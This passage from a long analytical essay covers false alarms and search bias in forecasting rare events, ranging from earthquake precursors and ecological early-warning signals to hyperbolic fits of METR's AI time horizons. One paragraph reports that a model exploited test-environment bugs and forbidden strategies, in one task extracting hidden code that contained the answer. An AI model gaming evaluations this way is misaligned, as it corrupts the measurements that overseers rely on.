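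The comparison slightly favors deceleration, because leaving A free gives the deceleration fit more flexibility to match the data. The team therefore used it to demonstrate what searching can do and did not test its significance. A defender could also reply that both patterns are real. *New observational information on the precursory accelerating and decelerating strain energy release* (Papazachos, Karakaisis and colleagues, 2006) studied both as precursors, using 46 earthquakes. That reply would be stronger if each pattern had its own characteristic distance or duration, but in California their ranges overlapped. An indicator that treats both speed-ups and slowdowns as warnings also has twice as many ways to raise a false alarm.

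### Running the same search on simulated earthquakes

Hardebeck's team built four kinds of simulated catalogue, none containing a precursor, to find out how much acceleration a search produces on its own. They ran the same automatic search on these and on the real catalogue, which had 42 main shocks of magnitude 6 or more. Earlier tests had treated real and simulated data differently. For example, Bowman's team had apparently tuned the time window for each real earthquake but used a uniform one for the simulations.

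The simplest catalogues scattered earthquakes at random in space and time. A second kind kept the real locations but shuffled the times and magnitudes. The other two used the epidemic-type aftershock sequence (ETAS) model, in which every earthquake can trigger more earthquakes. *Is the Number of Foreshocks Underestimated?* (2026) gives its formula, which in simplified notation is:

rate of earthquakes of magnitude m = [μ + Σ φ(time since, distance from and magnitude of each earlier earthquake)] × f(m)

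The background rate, μ, varies from place to place. Each earlier earthquake adds a contribution, φ, which is larger for bigger earthquakes and fades with time and distance. The last factor, f(m), is the distribution of magnitudes, which doesn't depend on earlier earthquakes. The model has no process that builds up to a large earthquake, so a foreshock is just an earthquake that happens to trigger a bigger one, either directly or through a chain of other earthquakes.

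The real catalogue had significantly more acceleration than either kind of catalogue without clustering in time, at above 95% confidence, but not significantly more than either ETAS version. A researcher who made only the first comparison would have concluded that the precursor was real.

Earthquakes come in bursts, so a search can produce apparent acceleration by choosing a window with a burst near the end. A large earthquake is also more likely during a burst, because there are more earthquakes. Acceleration may therefore carry some real information about risk, but forecasts based on aftershock statistics already use that information directly. The team suspected that accelerating moment release would predict no better than those forecasts.

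A non-significant difference across 42 main shocks can't rule out a weak signal. However, the test was biased in the claim's favour because it treated the values of C as independent. The windows of neighbouring earthquakes overlap and can share the same burst, so assuming independence overstates significance. The figure of 1 in 256, which comes from multiplying eight probabilities of one half, has the same flaw. If one earthquake in a shared catalogue has a low C, others are likely to have one too, so the true probability is far higher.

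### The link between region size and magnitude

Supporters also cited a finding by Bowman's team that the best radius, R, grew with the magnitude, M, of the main shock. The relation was log R ≈ 0.5M, so one extra unit of magnitude multiplies the radius by about 3.2. We would expect this if bigger earthquakes build up over bigger regions, and it would have let forecasters set the radius without tuning it.

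Hardebeck's team used the reported relationships to set the radius and duration for the eight earthquakes, instead of searching for values. With these settings, no significant acceleration remained before any of the earthquakes.

Hardebeck's team traced the relationship between main shock magnitude and best search radius to the minimum magnitude of the earthquakes counted. Bowman's team had generally counted earthquakes down to two units below the main shock, so down to magnitude 4 for a main shock of 6, but only down to 5 for a main shock of 7. Earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more are about a tenth as common as those of magnitude 4 or more. To collect as many in the same time, an analyst needs about ten times the area, and therefore about 3.2 times the radius if earthquakes are evenly spread. This rough calculation gives the reported slope of 0.5 without assuming any physical process that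 prepares the main shock. When Hardebeck's team counted down to magnitude 4 for every main shock, neither the best radius nor the best duration grew with the main shock's magnitude.

### The case for a real signal

The best physical argument for acceleration is the stress-accumulation model, which Mignan and colleagues tested on nine Californian earthquakes. In this model, the deep part of a fault slips silently and loads the locked part above it. Small earthquakes should speed up only where the surrounding crust gains stress (the loaded areas), not where it loses stress (the unloaded areas). The team removed many aftershocks from the catalogue, found the best circle for each main shock, and only then divided the circle into loaded and unloaded parts. C averaged 0.49 in the loaded parts and 0.80 in the unloaded parts, and was lower in the loaded part for all nine earthquakes.

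This was a better test than another search for low values, because the model predicts where the signal should be absent. But the loaded part usually filled more of the circle, so tuning the circle mostly tuned the loaded part. In two cases the unloaded part held fewer than five earthquakes, so the method automatically assigned it a C of 1. Hardebeck's team repeated the comparison on nine earthquakes, some of them the same, and tuned the loaded and combined areas separately. Restricting the search to loaded areas lowered C for three earthquakes, raised it for five and made no difference for one. Removing aftershocks did not make the signal stand out either, because low values became rarer in both the real and ETAS catalogues.

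Some evidence also suggests that false alarms are uncommon. An Australian search found acceleration in only two of 12 areas that had no large earthquake but had background activity similar to that of areas that did. With so few areas, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to nearly 50%. *Grid-Search for Accelerated Moment Release (AMR) Precursors to California Earthquakes* (2005) proposed counting false alarms in real Californian records, because earlier estimates had come from simulated catalogues.

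Mignan later argued that the catalogue used by Hardebeck's team left out the small earthquakes that carried the signal. In data from before the 2009 earthquake at L'Aquila, Italy, he found a significant precursor only when he included earthquakes below magnitude 3.4, whereas Hardebeck's team had used only those of magnitude 4 and above. He also argued that acceleration need not precede every large earthquake. Either point may be right, but both make the theory harder to test, because the minimum magnitude becomes another setting to adjust and a missing signal no longer counts against the theory.

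*Foreshocks and Their Potential Deviation from General Seismicity* (2019) reopened the question of whether clustering explains all foreshocks. Seif, Zechar and colleagues counted foreshocks down to magnitude 2.5 in southern California and compared the counts with 1,000 ETAS simulations. Main shocks in every size range had more foreshocks than the model predicted. However, they did not adjust for the number of tests they ran, and only six main shocks of magnitude 6 or more remained after they excluded those that looked like aftershocks.

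Their result also depends on the null model, because a model that underestimates triggering could produce an apparent excess of foreshocks even if no preparatory process exists. They first checked three versions of ETAS against the number of aftershocks and kept the one that matched in 77% of cases under their main definition. No version matched well enough for northern California or Italy, so they did not run the foreshock test there.

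The dispute continues. *How to quantify earthquake predictability?* (2026) reviews work in which ETAS-type clustering closely reproduces the observed foreshock probabilities, while *Is the Number of Foreshocks Underestimated?* still compares pure triggering with a model that adds a preparatory process. But even a confirmed excess would do little to support the claim of accelerating moment release, because Seif's team looked mainly at foreshocks within 40 km of the main shock in the last 3 to 10 days before it, and the older claim concerns years of activity across much larger regions.

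### A test with fixed settings

A forecaster doesn't know where the next main shock will be, so she can't tune a circle around it. Guilhem, Bürgmann and colleagues (2013) tested the method under this constraint in *Testing the accelerating moment release (AMR) hypothesis in areas of high stress*. They calculated C at every point on a grid over southern California, using the same settings everywhere.

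They began with the settings that earlier papers had published for three earthquakes. Low values of C appeared around each epicentre and in few other places. The team found this encouraging, since a signal that spread across the map would have meant false alarms, but the settings had been tuned to those same earthquakes.

With a common window of 30 years, a radius of 200 km and a minimum magnitude of 4.5, the result largely disappeared. The 1952 Kern County and 1989 Loma Prieta earthquakes were not in areas of clearly low C. The 1992 Landers earthquake was in an area with C values of 0.6 to 0.7, but the lowest values on the map were near Loma Prieta, where the large earthquake had already happened.

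The team then compared their maps with a model of how stress had built up and been released in the region since 1812. If acceleration reflects rising stress, C should be lower where stress is high. But C mostly ranged from 0.7 to 1 in both high-stress and low-stress areas. The exceptions were places where stress had risen by at least 30 bars, especially in the south, where C fell below 0.6. A magnitude 7.2 earthquake struck that southern area in 2010, which supporters could count as a success. However, the team's grid map for 1975 to 2005 had shown no significant area of low C, so whether the earthquake counts as a hit or a miss depends on the choices made in the analysis.

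The team could test a complete cycle at Parkfield, in central California, because earthquakes of about magnitude 6 have recurred there every few decades. Between the 1966 and 2004 earthquakes, C stayed close to 1 over most search distances, even when the team included events down to magnitude 2. Other researchers had seen unusual quiet at Parkfield, the opposite of acceleration, and announced in 1990 that the next earthquake should come within two years, but it didn't come until 2004.

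Guilhem's team accepted that small earthquakes can accelerate before a larger one, and cited a patch of fault off northeast Japan where activity increased before each of five repeating earthquakes of about magnitude 4.9. That patch is nearly isolated because the surrounding fault slips without earthquakes. Most faults interact with their neighbours, and the team saw little practical value in using the method on them.

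### Checking other indicators for the same problem

Anyone who proposes an indicator for capability jumps can run the same checks. Suppose a researcher finds that benchmark scores began rising faster before several past jumps. She should also search for slowdowns before those jumps, with the same choice of benchmarks and start dates and equally flexible curves. If she finds slowdowns about as often as speed-ups, the speed-ups are not evidence of a precursor.

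Her null model should also include the ordinary irregularities of the data. Releases may come in bursts, for example when several companies adopt a new technique at about the same time. A null model that spaces releases evenly would be as easy to beat as one that scatters earthquakes at random. Like Seif, she should first check that the model reproduces features of the data other than the proposed signal.

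She has to run the whole search on each simulated history, including every start date, benchmark and curve she tried on the real data, even those she abandoned. The fair comparison is between the best real result and the best result from each simulation. If 20 independent settings each have a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Real settings usually overlap, so this formula doesn't apply to them, but simulating the full search accounts for the overlap. The choice of start date alone can matter a good deal, as it does for METR's estimates of how fast time horizons double.

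Fixing one setting in advance avoids the counting, as long as the setting doesn't come from the events being tested. Guilhem's team did not fully meet that condition, because their 30-year window was the average of the windows that Bowman's team had fitted to past earthquakes. That choice should have made acceleration easier to find, but they still found no convincing sign of it.

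## Why most alarms for a rare event are false

An indicator can pass every check for search bias and still be wrong most of the time, simply because the event is rare.

### From hit rate to precision

Suppose a capability jump occurs in 2% of windows, and an indicator has an 80% hit rate and a 10% false-alarm rate. In 1,000 windows there are 20 jumps, and the indicator gives an alarm before 16 of them. It also gives an alarm in 98 of the 980 quiet windows. Only 16 of the 114 alarms, about 14%, are genuine.

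Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the precision for any set of rates. If b is the base rate, h the hit rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

precision = bh / (bh + (1 − b)f)

The term bh is the share of all windows with a genuine alarm, and (1 − b)f is the share with a false one. Half of all alarms are genuine when the two terms are equal. That requires f = bh/(1 − b) = 0.016/0.98, or about 1.6%, so the forecaster would have to eliminate about five in six false alarms. Raising the hit rate would help much less. An indicator that caught every jump would still have a precision of only 17% if its false-alarm rate stayed at 10%.

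The same rule is simpler in terms of odds:

odds of the event after an alarm = odds before the alarm × h/f

In the example, the odds before the alarm are 1 to 49 and h/f is 8, so the odds after it are 8 to 49. Because h/f describes the indicator and the starting odds describe the event, the same indicator can be very good for a common event but poor for a rare one.

| Base rate | Precision (80% hit rate, 10% false-alarm rate) |
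|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4% |
| 2% | 14% |
| 10% | 47% |
| 50% | 89% |

The base rate of capability jumps depends on the trend and margin the forecaster chose, and she has few past releases to estimate it from. Even if she knew the indicator's error rates exactly, if she could only place the base rate between 0.5% and 10%, the precision could be anywhere from 4% to 47%.

Medical statisticians face the same problem. In an example from *The reproducibility of research and the misinterpretation of p-values*, a positive result has a 26% chance of being false if the treatment's prior chance of working was 50%, and a 76% chance if it was 10%.

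An alarm with low precision can still be useful. Here an alarm raises the probability of a jump sevenfold, and the absence of one lowers it from 2% to under 0.5%. Acting on an alarm that is probably false can be right when missing the event would be very harmful.

### Watching many indicators at once

Watching more indicators produces more false warnings if a forecaster treats any single alarm as a warning. Suppose she watches 20 independent indicators, each with a false-alarm rate of 5%. In each window without a jump, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 64%. At a 2% base rate, her precision will be about 3%, even if the 20 indicators together never miss a jump.

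She would do better to wait until several indicators give an alarm at once. If the indicators are independent, four or more do so in only 1.6% of quiet windows, which is the false-alarm rate needed in the earlier example.

Correlation between the indicators changes both results. Quiet windows average one alarm each (20 × 5%) whether or not the indicators are correlated, but positive correlation bunches the alarms into fewer windows. If all 20 indicators always moved together, only 5% of quiet windows would have an alarm. If they formed four independent groups of five, with the members of each group always moving together, about 19% would. But at least five indicators would give an alarm in each of those windows, so waiting for four would give a false-alarm rate of 19% instead of 1.6%. Negative correlation spreads the alarms over more windows, and if no two indicators ever gave an alarm together,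 every quiet window would have exactly one.

Benchmark scores from the same few models are likely to be positively correlated. If ten of them start rising faster at once, that is much weaker evidence than ten independent signals would be.

### The prosecutor's fallacy

Precision is the share of alarms that are followed by an event, so calculating it requires data from periods without events as well as periods with them. Many studies of early warning signals start from known events and look back for a signal before each one. These studies can estimate the share of events that had a signal beforehand, but not precision, which is what a forecaster needs.

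Lawyers call this confusion the prosecutor's fallacy. *A Logical Framework for Forensic DNA Interpretation* describes it as mixing up the probability of the findings given a claim with the probability of the claim given the findings. Suppose a man is one of 1,000 equally likely suspects, so the odds of his guilt are 1 to 999. Evidence that is 250 times as probable if he is guilty as if he is innocent raises those odds to about 1 to 4, a probability of only 20%.

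Stock markets show how much periods without a crash matter when testing a warning indicator. *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical Transitions* found that prices had become more variable before every known crash in its data. The researchers then looked at lesser-known periods of rising markets, which a study limited to crashes would have left out, and found seven strong increases in variability with no crash afterwards.

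Looking only at known events can also create a false signal. Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings, ecologists at the University of California, Davis, showed this for a family of signals known as critical slowing down.

### Critical slowing down

Some systems have more than one stable state. A shallow lake, for example, can stay clear or murky. As nutrients slowly build up in a clear lake, it can reach a tipping point where the clear state stops being stable and the water abruptly turns murky. Near such a point, the lake takes longer to recover from small disturbances, which is called critical slowing down.

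The simplest equation with a tipping point of this kind, which mathematicians call a fold bifurcation, is

dx/dt = r − x²

Here x is the state of the system and r is the slowly changing conditions. When r is positive, the system has a stable state at x = √r and an unstable one at x = −√r. Near the stable state, the system recovers from a small disturbance at the rate 2√r. As r falls, the two states approach each other and the recovery rate falls. When r reaches zero, the states merge and vanish, and a real system moves to some distant state. If r drops from 1 to 0.04, the recovery rate drops from 2 to 0.4, so each disturbance lasts five times as long.

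Researchers can rarely disturb a lake on purpose and time its recovery, but weather and other random disturbances push it constantly. If the lake recovers at rate k and the disturbances have strength σ, the variance of the readings is σ²/(2k), and their autocorrelation, the correlation between readings one time unit apart, is e^(−k). With σ at 1, the drop in k from 2 to 0.4 raises the variance from 0.25 to 1.25 and the autocorrelation from 0.14 to 0.67. The readings vary more because disturbances accumulate, and each reading is closer to the previous one because the lake has had less time to recover. Variance and autocorrelation both depend on k, so an analyst who sees both rise doesn't have two independent warnings.

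Analysts compute the variance and autocorrelation in a window that slides along the record and is often half as long as the record. They then measure the trend with Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 1 if each value is higher than the last and around 0 if there is no trend. Successive windows share most of their data, so a standard significance test on this trend is invalid. In one of Boettiger and Hastings's simulations, the autocorrelation of a stable system rose by chance with a τ of 0.7.

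The theory does work under controlled conditions. *Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013) describes experiments in which researchers pushed yeast and cyanobacteria populations towards a tipping point, and the populations recovered more slowly as they approached it. Another team added a predator to one lake, kept a neighbouring lake as a control, and detected warning signals in the lake with the added predator. In these experiments the researchers already knew that a tipping point was likely and were driving the system towards it.

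### Systems that tipped by chance

A system can also tip without any change in its conditions, if a chance run of disturbances carries it into the other stable state. In *prosecutors fallacy*, a 2012 entry in his research notebook, Boettiger recalls suggesting to Hastings that some of the abrupt climate changes in historical records might have happened this way. Researchers had used those records as evidence that slowing down precedes a transition.

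Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, simulated a population with two stable states. Nothing in the model moved the population towards a tipping point, so every collapse was due to chance. They kept only the histories that ended in collapse and computed the usual indicators, variance and autocorrelation, for the period before it. The trends in both were skewed upwards compared with those in the full set of histories. A researcher who had collected these collapses as case studies would have concluded that critical slowing down preceded them, even though no slowing down had occurred.

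The ecologist John Drake argued that if these indicators tend to rise before a chance collapse, forecasters might use them to predict such collapses, which scientists had thought impossible. In *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions*, Boettiger and Hastings (2013) replied by repeating the analysis on large swings instead of collapses. One of their models had a single stable state, so it could not tip into another. They selected histories in which it strayed at least 4 units from that state, about 3.6 times its typical deviation, and the indicators again skewed upwards. The pattern therefore comes from any large swing, whether or not a transition follows.

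Drake could reply that a large swing matters in a system with two stable states, because it brings the system closer to the boundary between them. But in models of this kind, when conditions don't change, the future depends only on the current state, so a forecaster who knows how far the population has already fallen learns nothing more from the trend in its variance.

Large deviation theory, which deals with rare extremes in random processes, explains why any such warning comes late. For a swing of size L and noise of strength σ, the average wait grows as exp(L²/σ²), but the duration of the swing grows only roughly as log(L/σ). If L/σ rises from 2 to 4, the wait becomes about 160,000 times as long, while the swing takes only twice as long. The system spends nearly all its time near the stable state, where the risk of tipping is constant, and then crosses quickly. The indicators rise during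 the crossing, so the warning can't begin before then. Boettiger and Hastings note that even a fast crossing may leave managers time to act if the system itself is slow.

There may be exceptions where the risk follows a regular pattern. *Precursors to Rare Events in Stochastic Resonance* (2019) proposes an indicator for chance jumps in systems that an outside force pushes back and forth periodically. It also states that researchers have found few reliable indicators for jumps caused by noise.

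### Missed events against false alarms

The usual indicators can be weak even when a system is approaching a tipping point. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) measured how weak they were on three records: a simulated population in an increasingly toxic environment, a population of water fleas that experimenters had driven towards a crash in a laboratory tank, and a climate record from an Antarctic ice core, covering the approach to a glaciation.

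They fitted two models to each record, one of a stable system and one of a system approaching a fold bifurcation. They then generated 500 artificial records from each model and computed the indicators on all of them. An alarm on a record from the stable model is a false alarm, and a record from the bifurcation model that raises no alarm is a missed event. A lower alarm threshold catches more events but raises more false alarms.

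They compared the trend in variance with a likelihood method, which measures how much better the approaching-bifurcation model fits a record than the stable model does. The table gives each method's false-alarm rate when it catches 90% of approaching transitions, and the precision it would have if 2% of systems were approaching a transition.

| Record | Readings | False alarms, variance | False alarms, likelihood | Precision, variance | Precision, likelihood |
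|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 40 | 49% | 55% | 3.6% | 3.2% |
| Water fleas | 16 | 81% | 35% | 2.2% | 5.0% |
| Antarctic ice core | 121 | 93% | 0% | 1.9% | about 75% or more |

An alarm from the variance indicator on the water-flea or ice-core record would leave the forecaster's estimate almost unchanged at 2%. A stricter threshold doesn't solve this problem. With false alarms limited to 5%, the indicator caught 25% of transitions in the simulated population and only about 5% in the other two records, no more than chance would. The likelihood method caught 61% in the simulated population, 34% in the water-flea record and 100% in the ice-core record.

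The ice-core result shows how well a test can perform with a long record and a precise model. Zero false alarms in 500 simulations is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 0.6%, so the table gives the precision as about 75% or more instead of 100%. The test also favours the likelihood method, because the artificial records came from the same two models that the method compares. Boettiger and Hastings describe the test as a best case for both methods. A real record may fit neither model. The two researchers also had to interpolate the ice-core data to get evenly spaced readings, which they say adds artificial autocorrelation.

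### Transitions without warning, and warnings without transitions

Critical slowing down requires conditions to change slowly and disturbances to stay small. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, 2026) lists several ways real systems break these requirements. Conditions can change faster than the system can follow, so that it leaves a state that would have remained stable under slower change. A single large shock, such as a megafire, can also push a healthy system straight into another state. The jump in language models' arithmetic after a change in prompting resembles the effect of such a shock.

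Some gradual approaches to a sudden change also give no warning. In a simulated food chain that Boettiger and colleagues describe, a small increase in environmental randomness drove the top predator extinct without any prior change in any species' variance. In another model, the variance fell as predation pushed the prey towards extinction. Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013) found in *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning* that the common warning signals can be absent even in relatively simple ecological models, because whether a variable slows down depends on the direction in which the system is losing stability. Tracking the wrong species may therefore reveal no warning.

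An analyst who doesn't know the mechanism therefore doesn't know whether to expect a rise or a fall. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes recommend either testing for both or using a model of the system to predict the direction. Testing for both makes a false alarm more likely, as it did when seismologists searched for both accelerations and slowdowns.

Some false alarms have physical rather than statistical causes, and more data would not remove them. Variance rises if the weather becomes more variable, or if a new instrument measures less precisely, even when the system recovers as quickly as ever. A less precise instrument adds no danger. More variable weather does make a chance transition more likely, so an alarm may be justified in that case even though recovery hasn't slowed. The signals also appear before smooth, harmless transitions, and *Systematically false positives in early warning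 signal analysis* (Jäger and Füllsack, 2019) identifies classes of systems that always show them without ever having a critical transition.

### The defenders' case and a test on nine lakes

Defenders of these signals accept many of the limits. *Flickering as an early warning signal* states that slowing down is not relevant in very noisy systems, which tip long before they reach a bifurcation, and instead studies how such systems jump back and forth between states. Dakos, Boulton and colleagues (2024) give the broadest defence in *Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems*. They reviewed case studies from many fields and found that most early warnings detected tipping points well in most of the case studies.

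That is evidence that the signals often appear before real transitions, but it is mainly about hit rates. A signal with a high hit rate can still have low precision, which is hard to detect from case studies if few of them include systems that stayed stable.

O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, included the stable cases. They collected long plankton records from nine lakes and classified each lake's plant and animal plankton separately by whether it had undergone a critical transition. This gave 44 time series from communities that had tipped and 242 from those that had not. They tried several ways of removing trends and seasonal cycles and kept the ones that worked best on the communities that had tipped, so the test favoured the signals.

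Most indicators did no better than chance. The best group of methods, which combined data from several species and used a growing window of data, classified 59% of monthly series and 71% of yearly series correctly. The uncertainty ranges, 38% to 77% and 47% to 87%, both included 50%.

A high hit rate can be misleading. One version of EWSNet, a machine-learning model trained to recognise approaching transitions, detected 92% of the transitions in monthly data but also raised false alarms for 80% of the series without one. If those rates held across all 286 series, about 17% of its alarms would be genuine, whereas picking series at random would be right 15% of the time. Another version, which used differently scaled data, detected only 12% of transitions and raised false alarms for 23% of the series without one, so it was more likely to raise an alarm when no transition was coming than when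 one was.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that they did not tune EWSNet to each lake, as its developers recommend doing, and that their classification of the lakes is a best guess from observational data. The 44 series come from only four communities that tipped, so they provide far fewer than 44 independent tests, and a much better indicator could have done poorly on those four by chance. But the result for stable lakes is based on many more communities, and the version of EWSNet with the high hit rate gave a false alarm four times out of five there.

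## Why a forecast must bound the size of the event

Even if a forecaster's alarms were always right, she would still have to say how large the event will be. She can't get this from a time-to-failure curve, because the curve rises to infinity and so passes through every possible size.

A forecast of "a jump" with no minimum size is too easy to meet. In early 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic, had a time horizon of 12 hours, twice that of the previous leader, released two months earlier. But Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, so the true gain could have been anywhere from zero to elevenfold. A useful minimum therefore has to be larger than the measurement error.

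A forecast that sets no maximum size for the jump can't guide preparation. A company could prepare for models that handle tasks twice as long as today's, or a thousand times as long, but the two plans would have little in common.

### An infinite population by November 2026

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" in *Science*. They calculated that the human population would approach infinity on that date if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years.

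The usual model of population growth has a ceiling. As numbers rise, competition for food and space lowers the growth rate, and the population levels off. The three researchers argued that humans are different because they communicate and cooperate, so a larger population may be better at overcoming natural limits. They therefore let the growth rate rise with the population, N:

dN/dt = a₀ N^(1 + 1/k)

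The solution is the time-to-failure curve again, with the population in place of the earthquake rate:

N = K / (t₀ − t)^k

They fitted it by least squares to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to the 1950s, and obtained these constants:

- t₀ = 2026.87 ± 5.50 years
- K = (1.79 ± 0.14) × 10¹¹
- k = 0.990 ± 0.009

The decimal .87 corresponds to 13 November. The exact day was a joke, since the stated uncertainty runs from spring 2021 to spring 2032. The fit was good, though, with a typical error of about 7%.

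| Date | Population from the formula | Real population |
|---|---|---|
| November 1993 | 5.6 billion | about 5.6 billion |
| November 2016 | 18 billion | about 7.5 billion |
| 13 November 2025 | 179 billion | about 8.3 billion |
| 13 October 2026 | 2.1 trillion | about 8.3 billion |
| 12 November 2026 | 62 trillion | about 8.3 billion |

One year before the date, the formula was too high by a factor of about 22. A planner in 1960 would also have had no reason to prepare for any one of the last three numbers rather than the others. The real population in November 2025 falls outside even the range allowed by the uncertainty in t₀. With the other constants unchanged, the formula gives 28 billion for that month if the singularity comes at the late end of the range, and a population that became infinite four years earlier if it comes at the early end.

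*Von Foerster's 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (UA.News, 2026) cites the historian Alan MacEachern, who says the formula was more accurate in the 1970s and 1980s than most demographers' forecasts, and that the real population began to fall behind it only around 1993. But the growth rate had peaked in the early 1960s, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen points out in the same article. The formula requires that rate to keep rising, from about 1.5% a year in 1960 to 3% in 1993 and 99% in November 2025. Anyone who compared growth rates instead of totals could have seen the forecast failing well before 1993.

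The equation's feedback was also the wrong explanation for the growth. Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026), a Hungarian news article, attributes the growth to medicine, hygiene and food production, which allowed more children to survive. As mortality fell, families had fewer children, partly because of contraception and the move to cities. The birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, according to IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026). The 1960 paper had named halving the birth rate as the way to stop growth.

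Von Foerster's team also thought their date was becoming more certain. They calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted it to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Leinauer's team looks for this kind of convergence in landslide forecasts. Von Foerster's predictions converged for more than a thousand years, but the event didn't happen.

Later forecasts replace the singularity with a finite peak. Yakovenko (2025), in *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, found that the hyperbola fits only from about 1700, when fossil fuels came into wide use, and that the population stopped following it in the 21st century. His modified curve peaks in 2030. The latest United Nations projection, which Origo reports, peaks at 10.3 billion people in 2084. The two peaks are 54 years apart, but a planner can use the United Nations projection because it includes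 the size of the peak.

### A hyperbola fitted to METR's time horizons

In 2025 a contributor to the online forum LessWrong applied the same idea to AI. He fitted METR's time horizons, H, with the curve

H = C / (tf − t)^p

and found that it had a much smaller squared error than an exponential. The date depended on the exponent. With p at 1, the time horizon became infinite on 6 November 2025, with p at 2 on 6 May 2026, and with p at 3 on 15 November 2026. Each further unit moved the date by about six and a half months.

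The data were not enough to determine the exponent p. The error kept shrinking until p reached 40, but the author stopped at 3 because exponents in physical systems are usually around 1 and he expected the singularity to come within a few months of the first models that could do month-long tasks. Over the range of the data, a power law with a very large exponent and a distant singularity is almost identical to an exponential, so the improving fit at higher p was already a hint that a singularity was not needed to explain the data. If the author's dates kept moving at the same pace as p rose, an exponent of 40 would put the singularity in the mid-2040s.

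Another contributor, gjm, then found an error in the comparison. The author had fitted the hyperbola to the raw time horizons, but the exponential to their logarithms. Fitting raw values mostly minimises the errors on the largest ones, because those errors dominate the sum of squares. Fitting logarithms gives equal weight to proportional errors, so a 20% error at two minutes counts as much as a 20% error at two hours. The author had then judged both curves by their squared errors in hours, which put the exponential at a disadvantage.

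| How gjm fitted both curves | Error of the exponential | Error of the hyperbola (p = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| To the time horizons | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| To their logarithms | 1.3 | 6.9 |

On equal terms the exponential was better both times. The author accepted the correction and added it to his post.

gjm fitted three curves to the data: an exponential, a double exponential, which grows much faster in the long run, and an S-shaped curve, which levels off. By eye, all three matched the data about equally well, so the exponential's fit did not establish that growth would stay exponential. He considered the exponential reasonable for short-term forecasts and advised extreme caution beyond that.

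### Failed dates and a test suite at its ceiling

All three dates have now passed. The first prediction was clearly wrong, because METR later measured finite horizons of about 6 and then 12 hours. The other two are harder to judge from METR's original tasks.

The constants in the two posts show what each curve predicted at intermediate dates, if a working month is 167 hours.

| Curve | Early February 2026 | Mid-October 2026 |
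|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 6 hours | 20 hours |
| Hyperbola, p = 2 | 21 hours | already infinite |
| Hyperbola, p = 3 | 10 hours | about 7,600 hours, or nearly four working years |

METR's estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours, is compatible with all three. The 12-hour estimate was closer to the hyperbola with p = 3 than to the exponential, so in February a defender of the singularity could reasonably have claimed that the forecast matched the data so far.

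By May, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had reached the upper edge of METR's suite, at roughly 16 hours, according to Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*. A suite can estimate a model's horizon only if it contains tasks that the model fails. If a model solves nearly all of them, the result would be the same whether its horizon was 20 hours, 2,000 hours or infinite. So the suite alone could neither confirm nor refute a singularity on 6 May.

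A second problem appeared in June, when METR (2026) found that its measurement of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated cheating. The model exploited bugs in the test environment or used forbidden strategies more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

On other tests, AI systems were still well short of the maximum score. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news article, reports OpenAI's own figures for research tasks that its staff assigned to AI agents. The agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person 2 to 4 hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take 4 to 8 hours, up from 13%. OpenAI cautions that employees may have changed which tasks they delegate. Even so, the agents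 failed most of the longer tasks, so they are far from an infinite horizon on this kind of work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee.

METR addressed the ceiling on 20 November, five days after the last of the three dates, by publishing an updated evaluation in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It includes tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original suite, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The later dates have therefore failed too, although new tasks were needed to show this.

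A forecaster can avoid this uncertainty by predicting a finite value. The hyperbola with p = 3 implied a horizon of one month by late July 2026. A tester could have prepared month-long tasks in advance and used them to check the prediction.

### Pedersen's date and AI 2027's curve

In the partly joking essay *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, Pedersen fitted hyperbolas to five measures of AI progress and announced a date in 2034, to the millisecond. When he fitted all five together, the best-fitting date was always the latest one he allowed, because a hyperbola with a distant singularity is nearly a straight line. Only one series favoured a finite date by itself, a count of research papers about "emergent" AI behaviour. The date therefore refers to the moment when researchers would publish infinitely many papers. Pedersen acknowledges that the other four series, which include test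 scores and prices, fit a line better.

A more serious dispute concerns *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Its timeline model predicts when AI will do the coding work of a top company's best engineer, but much faster and more cheaply. The forecasters gave substantial weight to a "superexponential" curve, in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before.

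If the first doubling takes T₀, all the doublings together take

T₀ (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = T₀ / 0.1 = 10 T₀

The sum is finite although the number of doublings is infinite. With the model's central estimate of 4.5 months for T₀, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months. Written as a function of time, it is

H = H₀ (1 − 0.1 t/T₀)^(−6.6)

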